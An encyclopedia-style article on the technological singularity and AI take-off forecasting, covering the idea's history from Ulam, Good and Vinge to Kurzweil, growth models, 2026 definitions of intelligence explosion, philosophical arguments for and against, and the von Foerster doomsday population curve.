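# The singularity and take-off in AI forecasting

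## The meaning and origin of the singularity idea

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world faster than people can predict. In the usual story, researchers build an AI system about as capable as themselves, which helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next, with each round taking less time than the last. Writers on the subject call this loop recursive self-improvement, and most call the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, however long it takes. Mathematicians used the word "singularity" first, in the stricter sense of a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero.

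People use the word "singularity" for at least three separate claims. The first is that technology of all kinds is improving faster and faster, and has been for a long time. The second is that past a certain point, nobody can predict what will happen. The third is that machines that design machines will set off an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished these claims in 2007 and objected when people conflated them.

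Any one of these claims can be true without the others. General acceleration does not require thinking machines. Forecasters can become unable to predict the future for reasons unrelated to computers, such as a large enough war. An explosion of machine intelligence might be quite predictable in outline, or might end after one or two rounds of improvement.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" entered this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning intelligent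 machines. The sentence before it is about von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Later writers have read more into Ulam's sentence. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) presented the words as a quotation from von Neumann and took them to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam described acceleration and a limit to what can continue, but did not specify that the acceleration was exponential.

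Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the idea that machines might overtake people as early as about 1951, in a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester titled *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951). *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's view of intelligent machines, quotes a passage in which he reasoned that once machines had begun to think, they would probably overtake people before long. They would not die, and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In that passage, the machines improve through conversation rather than by designing their successors.

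In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Philosophers and economists have argued since then over whether "unquestionably" is justified. Good also made an early guess about take-off, which was that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent.

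Good's most famous line is that this machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes the line without the condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed example is his short article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as a "first in-print fling" at the subject. Vinge wrote in the article that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was worried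 partly as a novelist, because an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave the idea its standard form. It describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He credited Good with the idea of a runaway growth in intelligence, but not with its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. This is a little unfair to Good,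 who had acknowledged that the human race might become redundant.

Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions. Yet his 1993 essay discusses at some length what might follow, including human extinction. This leaves a weaker claim about the limit to prediction, that forecasts which assume human-level minds are in control stop working once that assumption fails.

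Kurzweil returned the emphasis to accelerating change. The 2005 book describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life, and people merge with their machines. Kurzweil says that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture, only what looks like one to an unenhanced human looking ahead. Good's loop is also part of the account. On the book's website, Kurzweil describes machine intelligence that redesigns itself in ever quicker cycles until unaided humans can no longer follow. But the limit to prediction is much weaker than in earlier accounts. Kurzweil argues that people today can have useful thoughts about what comes after the Singularity, just as physicists can reason about the inside of black holes without having been there.

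### Shapes of growth

Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth has no singularity, because the growing quantity stays finite at every date. For example, a quantity that doubles every 10 years grows by the same percentage each year (about 7%). It reaches 4 times its starting size after 20 years and 1,024 times after a century.

Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before: 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The times add up to a finite total,

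10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20,

so every doubling in the endless series finishes within 20 years. If the quantity starts at 1, its size after t years is 20 / (20 − t), which is the 1/x curve again, with x standing for the time left. The name for this is hyperbolic growth. Its annual rate begins at 5%, reaches 10% after ten years and 20% after fifteen, and keeps climbing. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind of singular growth, meaning growth that would become infinite at a finite date if the model held that long. No physical quantity does become infinite, so the date marks a time by which the model must have broken down.

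Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, does not always lead to a singularity. For example, if successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the doubling times shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity remains finite at every date. The same is true of the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil finds in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

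| Doublings completed | Size | Exponential: 10 years each | Super-exponential: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … years | Hyperbolic: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 2 | 4 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 3 | 8 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 4 | 16 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 100 | year 29.3 | year 19.98 |
| 20 | about 1 million | year 200 | year 36 | ten minutes before year 20 |

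The last two columns matter most for forecasting. They match exactly for the first two doublings and are only ten months apart at the third. Someone with noisy data on three doublings could not tell which curve the data followed, even though only one of the curves reaches infinity in finite time.

A single equation covers exponential and hyperbolic growth. In it, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, where p is the growth exponent. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and follows the halving series above when p = 2. For any constant p greater than 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, so the doublings add up to a finite time and the model has a singularity. The singularity may still be far off. With p = 1.1 and a first doubling of 10 years, it is about 150 years away.

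One of Kurzweil's illustrations is easy to misread as implying that progress accelerates towards a final date. Kurzweil reckoned that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same amount again in only seven. If the intervals kept halving, the series would end in 2028. But Kurzweil's figures rest on the rule that the pace of progress doubles every decade, which is plain exponential growth. Under that rule, successive twenty-year amounts of progress take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time keeps growing without limit. Exponential growth always makes equal amounts of progress come faster, even though each doubling takes the same time.

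### From singularity to take-off speed

If the growth rates stay finite, the next question is how fast the change would be. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguished a hard take-off from a soft one. The transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours in a hard take-off and decades, perhaps more than a century, in a soft one. Vinge thought this difference might determine whether foresight is useful, since nobody can plan much in a few hundred hours.

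Yudkowsky predicted a hard take-off. In a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he argued that AI capability would rise quickly, over weeks or hours, and within a single project rather than across the world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and quite possibly with coining it, as an extension of Good's argument. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds of take-off: fast, lasting minutes to days; moderate, lasting months or years; and slow, lasting decades or centuries. He treated the speed as a ratio, with the effort and skill going into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. This shifted the debate from whether an explosion is conceivable to how those two quantities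 change as AI gets better.

Measuring a take-off in hours or decades requires a starting point, and people can argue for years over whether AI has reached human level. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test that avoids this problem by using world economic output. Under his test, a take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. The four-year doubling must finish first because a sudden one-year doubling also doubles output over any four-year span that contains it, so without this condition nearly every take-off would count as slow.

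Christiano's "slow" take-off is misleadingly named. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, while world output has lately grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow take-off would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval. Unlike a fast take-off, it would come with warning, because anyone watching the statistics would see a complete four-year doubling before growth became much faster.

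The hyperbolic curve 20 / (20 − t) passes the test for a slow take-off. It doubles between year 12 and year 16, two years before its first one-year doubling begins in year 18 and ends in year 19. Growth can therefore be headed for a mathematical singularity and still count as a slow take-off. Failing the test requires a jump, in which the economy grows at ordinary rates until an AI system arrives that is much better than anything before it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether to expect such a jump. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to transform the economy before AI that is excellent at it arrived. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to arrive before most of that economic effect had appeared.

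### Two definitions from 2026

Researchers still had not agreed on the vocabulary by September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. The signatories of this policy paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going "to infinity in finite time". The definitions differ even though Cunningham's group thanks Alan Chan for comments and lists the policy paper among its references for these terms.

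The definitions apply to different futures. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as productive for two years, and then the gains run out. A year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and the two years would produce twenty years' worth. This would be an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but not under Cunningham and colleagues', because progress was not heading toward infinity. Suppose instead that capability follows the 10, 5, 2.5 series. Cunningham and colleagues' definition would then apply from the first day, when growth is only 5% a year, while Chan and colleagues' would not apply during the first decade.

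Cunningham and colleagues use a second term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for many of the intermediate cases. It means that AI alone keeps progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In the simplest version of their model, capabilities would grow to infinity if the feedback loop stayed above the critical strength permanently. They do not expect it to, because the loop can weaken as it runs short of data, experiments or people. The result would then be a growth spurt. They add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

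"Recursive self-improvement" also has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The useful sense falls between these two and covers AI that helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, whether or not progress speeds up.

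The looser of the two definitions of an intelligence explosion is better for forecasting, because finite computers can satisfy it and an observer could tell when they had. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how many years of progress must fit into how many months. Neither definition concerns the economy, so neither matches Christiano's test. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen with little effect on world output. Sam Altman of OpenAI more or less announced in June 2025 that the singularity had begun, but such a claim can't be judged true or false until someone specifies a definition.

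The two groups agree about the situation in 2026. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

### The early dates

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all put dates on the event, and each was dating something different.

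Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, so this allowed a little under forty years, and nobody built one in that time. The machine must far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, so falling short at a single activity disqualifies it. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fell short in 2026, failing some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. The paper's forecast of the machine's design has proved much more accurate. Good expected a very large artificial neural network, working massively in parallel, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement and highly able with language. He also suggested connecting the neurons with miniature radio transmitters, which has not happened.

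Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four routes, and the upheaval comes afterwards. He gave calendar dates because the science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this within thirty years for thirty years. In the abstract of the same essay, Vinge more boldly predicted that the technological means would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. In his 2003 comments, he still thought the longer range, ending in 2030, was reasonable.

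Vinge's range has four years left and looks much more plausible than it did in 2003. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023, and they sometimes beat the experts. A tentative extrapolation of recent trends puts months-long research projects within reach by the middle of 2028. It is less clear whether that would meet Vinge's criterion. He never said how much greater than human an intelligence had to be, or at how many things, and a system can be far better than people at some kinds of work while failing at others.

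On the book's website, Kurzweil sets the Singularity at 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expects machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. When the radio programme Science Friday asked him about both dates around the time of his 2024 sequel, he kept 2045 and said that the 2029 milestone would probably arrive early. He has not been right about how machines would come to match human intelligence. The website predicted that researchers would achieve human-level software by reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of all of it by the mid-2020s. According to Chan and colleagues, progress has instead relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations.

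The research group AI Impacts raised an odder problem with 2045 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, asking why the profound and disruptive change should wait for a billionfold surplus of machine intelligence when the events Kurzweil forecasts for the early 2030s look disruptive enough. The answer depends on take-off speed. Human-level machines in 2029 and a Singularity in 2045 imply a take-off of about sixteen years, which is long even for Bostrom's "moderate" band. Anyone who expects a take-off of weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky describes, should predict almost the same date for both.

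## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
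5. The same goes for the new machine, and for each of its successors.
6. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good didn't spell out step 4, but the philosopher David Chalmers did in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if the machine can improve on the best design people are capable of, and people designed the machine, then it can improve on itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, and large groups build AI systems. A machine slightly cleverer than the best engineer might still be a worse designer than the company that built it. Step 4 therefore needs a far more capable machine, or a great many copies of a slightly more capable one.

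The move from step 5 to step 6 has a larger gap. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its designer, so step 5 always holds, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows for this. It notes that Good merely implied that the design step can repeat, and it still counts a process as recursive self-improvement if its gains quickly fizzle out.

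Good's argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. A parody shows how much the argument depends on this premise. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers recounts a teacher's suggestion that Good's argument should apply equally to teaching. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers, so it would train a still better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This is hard to believe, perhaps because a pupil's brain can only take in so much. The two arguments have the same form, so if Good's succeeds, it must be because of some fact about machines.

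### Chalmers's version

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. A take-off far slower than the one Yudkowsky describes would still fit this timeline.

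In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. The second premise requires people to build the first AI with an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers considers machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, to be extendible.

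The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a more exact version of the premise missing from Good's argument. If it holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold for one workable kind of system over those 49 generations, not for every possible mind or indefinitely.

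Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow a hundredfold. To accommodate them, Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities. Gains in the first, such as programming ability, must lead to further gains in that same capacity. The second can be any capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, as long as large enough gains in the first lead to gains in the second. He then lists possible obstacles.

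| Obstacle | How it would stop an explosion | Chalmers's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | Humans are already close to the maximum | Surprising if evolution had just reached it |
| Failure of take-off | Humans cannot build anything cleverer than themselves | They probably can |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain leads to a smaller one | Perhaps the most serious structural obstacle |
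| Weak correlation | Programming ability explodes, but little else improves | An open question |
| Situational defeaters | Disasters or shortages of resources | Possible, though energy should last for many generations |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines decline to build successors, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely obstacle |

Only the last two rows are "defeaters" in Chalmers's sense, which are things that stop systems from using a capacity they have. All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters", so someone who expects governments to ban advanced AI can accept the entire argument and still forecast no intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with nearly all of this analysis. Like Chalmers, he considers disinclination the most likely defeater, though he doesn't think it very likely.

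Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### One project or a whole economy

In a 2008 debate on their shared blog, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines would transform the world but disagreed about who would improve them. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull ahead because a few deep insights might separate a mediocre AI from one able to rewrite its own code. Each rewrite would then make the AI better at rewriting itself. He thought this loop would run at a pace comfortable for humans only if returns diminished at an unusually precise rate. At almost any other rate, improvement would either stall or become explosively fast.

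Hanson replied that useful intelligence consists mostly of a vast stock of knowledge and small innovations. No project could produce all of these alone, and rivals would buy, copy or reinvent the good ones. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to use his laboratory's computer tools to build better tools. The tools were excellent, but the laboratory didn't outgrow the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback in Engelbart's project was very weak, since the tools didn't change the researchers' brains. Hanson also cited earlier accelerations in economic growth, which had spread well beyond the places where they began.

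Later events have favoured Yudkowsky and Hanson on different points. Fairly simple learning methods, given enough data and computing power, have done far better than the hand-built stores of knowledge that Hanson took seriously in 2008. But several leading companies have stayed close to one another, as Hanson would have expected. This is weaker evidence for his view than it looks, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

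Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano's 2018 case for continuous take-off includes a good reply. Evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain in that ability could be possible but not appear until some other change happened to produce it. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find and sell half-working versions of a powerful ability years before the full version, unless no half-working version is possible.

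Christiano similarly argued that by the time machines can do a whole research process unaided, people will be adding only a little to it, so removing them will cause no sudden jump. This holds if machines can work around whatever they do badly. But if one task that only humans can do is holding up everything else, automating it will cause a jump. These arguments allow for an explosion but suggest that it would have visible stages along the way.

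In 2021, as a test case, Christiano gave about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, and both had thought it unlikely.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

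Thorstad first argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof, because their claim about growth is extraordinary and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a fair objection to the hypothesis he describes, which includes Bostrom's model of intelligence approaching infinity after eighteen months. It is much weaker against the claim that automation could fit several years of AI progress into one. Thorstad himself says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

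Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. Economists have measured this effect in many fields, and Thorstad argues that it would compound over many cycles of self-improvement. But progress can still speed up if the amount of research grows fast enough. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 50% more research than the last, but also doubles the research that the AI does per month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down. Thorstad's definition allows both outcomes, since it covers only what a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research the AI does.

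Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Yudkowsky had already given the standard reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argued that clever agents look for ways round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when some medieval resource ran short. He added that a process can have a limit and still be very fast. A tenfold speed-up would fall short of a singularity by Thorstad's standard, but it would compress a decade of AI research into a year, which is an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

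Thorstad's fifth and most original reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research that found only linear gains in performance from exponential growth in computing power in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

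Whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess and Go players, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers admits that his thesis has the same weakness. If it holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Since neither side can settle the dispute by choosing a scale, it is better to argue about how long it takes to produce the next, better AI system, which doesn't depend on how anyone scores intelligence.

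Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by observing that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the dawn of computing, when good ideas were easy to find, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both objections succeed. Thorstad also doubted that Turing's machines had any design ability of their own, but this objection is out of date because current AI systems plainly have some.

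His case against Bostrom needs a little algebra. Written as an equation, Bostrom's ratio is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort going in and recalcitrance is the effort that one unit of improvement costs. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the rate is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom justified the second assumption by supposing that capability had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistor numbers) plus software progress.

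Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, each doubling of transistor numbers took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. This is an error in Bostrom's argument, but correcting it weakens the argument less than Thorstad supposes. A doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million over that period. Recalcitrance is the effort required per unit rather than per doubling, so it still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With the corrected figures, the growth exponent in Bostrom's model falls from 2 to about 1.8, which is still singular growth. Thorstad's conclusion that the model wouldn't yield even exponential growth therefore depends on his fifth reason, that intelligence grows much less than proportionately with the number of transistors.

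Thorstad's objections to the rest of Bostrom's evidence are stronger. Bostrom suggests that an AI might improve quickly by reading the Library of Congress or by running on more hardware. Thorstad answers that such gains are plausible but give no reason to expect a long series of them. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. This is possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that it is likely.

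### Environment and threshold

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He held that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so nobody can increase it without limit by improving the brain alone. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds without any pattern, while the actual world is full of patterns. He added that the theorem also applies to humans, who nevertheless solve far more problems than octopuses do.

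Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that a person raised alone in the jungle would not invent computers, and concluded that civilisation, not any single mind, designs AI. Yudkowsky responded with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. AI research is more like Go than medicine is, because it also runs largely on computers, but large experiments take time and no score shows which research questions are good. Yudkowsky is still right about the more general point that proving a mind needs some experience doesn't prove it needs decades of it.

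Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries produce better tools for making discoveries, yet it advances at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hamper a unified machine. This explanation is the weakest part of his reply, because he offers little evidence for it and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas explains the same facts.

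The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. He saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Proponents rarely say whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the smartest one who ever lived. In a point-by-point response, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, suggests that human intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal computer. But an ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, so this can't be what makes human intelligence special. Chalmers has a better answer, which doesn't require human intelligence to be a tipping point. Any system that can improve itself well enough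 could start the process, even if it is below the human level overall. The human level matters only because humans currently do the research, and machines can take that over one task at a time.

Walsh also argued that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) responds that machines may gain both speed and better ways of representing problems. Speed also matters much more for a mind that can already do research. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in years, and observes that it would be many levels beyond us even if its thoughts were no deeper than theirs.

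Walsh's favourite objection was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns tasks. He noted that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning. Yampolskiy conceded that this was probably the best of Walsh's six arguments. It described the AI of 2016 fairly well, although researchers that year used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the early, minor cases of automated AI research. AI has since taken on much more of that research, so the remaining question is how much it can improve the way AI learns.

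Walsh observed that, with diminishing returns, a machine could improve itself infinitely often and still never double its intelligence. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. He is right, but that sum grows very slowly. If the first generation improves intelligence by 10%, the second by 10/2%, the third by 10/3% and so on, a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or nearly two billion years at a thousand generations a second.

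### Which premises need evidence

Good's first three steps are true by definition for any machine that meets his description. Logic is also enough to reject the extreme positions, since an endless chain of improvements doesn't guarantee an explosion and diminishing returns don't rule one out. Whether anyone will build a machine good enough to replace an entire research organisation is a question of fact. The missing premise is also a question of fact, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it in a form that researchers can test: AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Motivational defeaters depend instead on decisions that people have yet to make.

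Evidence about the missing premise also has to cover enough generations, because two or three rounds of successful self-improvement would fit both the series that stalls at 21% and the one that reaches a hundredfold. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), published that November, still treats it as an open question whether such gains compound. To answer it, researchers would have to measure the gain from each generation, the time and resources each one takes, and how far progress in AI research carries over to other abilities.

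## The long-run record of population and economic growth

Throughout history, people have used each set of tools to make better ones, and growth has sped up. World population took thousands of years to double in prehistory but less than forty years after 1960. If growth has been super-exponential for most of history, a further acceleration driven by AI would continue an old pattern. That makes such an acceleration more plausible, but how much more depends on which curve the record follows and why growth sped up.

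### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make each person better at surviving. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, which leads to the formula

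population = K / (years left until doomsday)^k.

They fitted the curve to the data by least squares, which gave a K of 179 billion, a k of 0.99 and a doomsday date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That date is Friday 13 November 2026, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a University of Illinois alumni profile. Since k is so close to 1, the fitted curve is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve with a growth exponent of 2. Its typical error was about 7%.

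The date was partly a joke, but the fit was real. The paper argues seriously for limiting births and says that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on Friday 13 November 2026. The table compares the formula's values with population estimates, in billions. The estimates up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones from the United Nations.

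| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and fallen to 1.8% in the 1980s, when the curve required 2.4%. For about two decades after growth began to slow, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was still working.

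### People and ideas

Kremer offered an economic explanation for the curve. An idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × population,

where g measures how inventive each person is. The other half of the loop comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When better technology raises incomes above a certain level, people have more surviving children, and the extra mouths bring incomes back down. Technology therefore produces more people rather than richer people. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so

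growth rate of population = 3g × population.

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, as in von Foerster's hyperbola. In Kremer's data, which go back to one million BC, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

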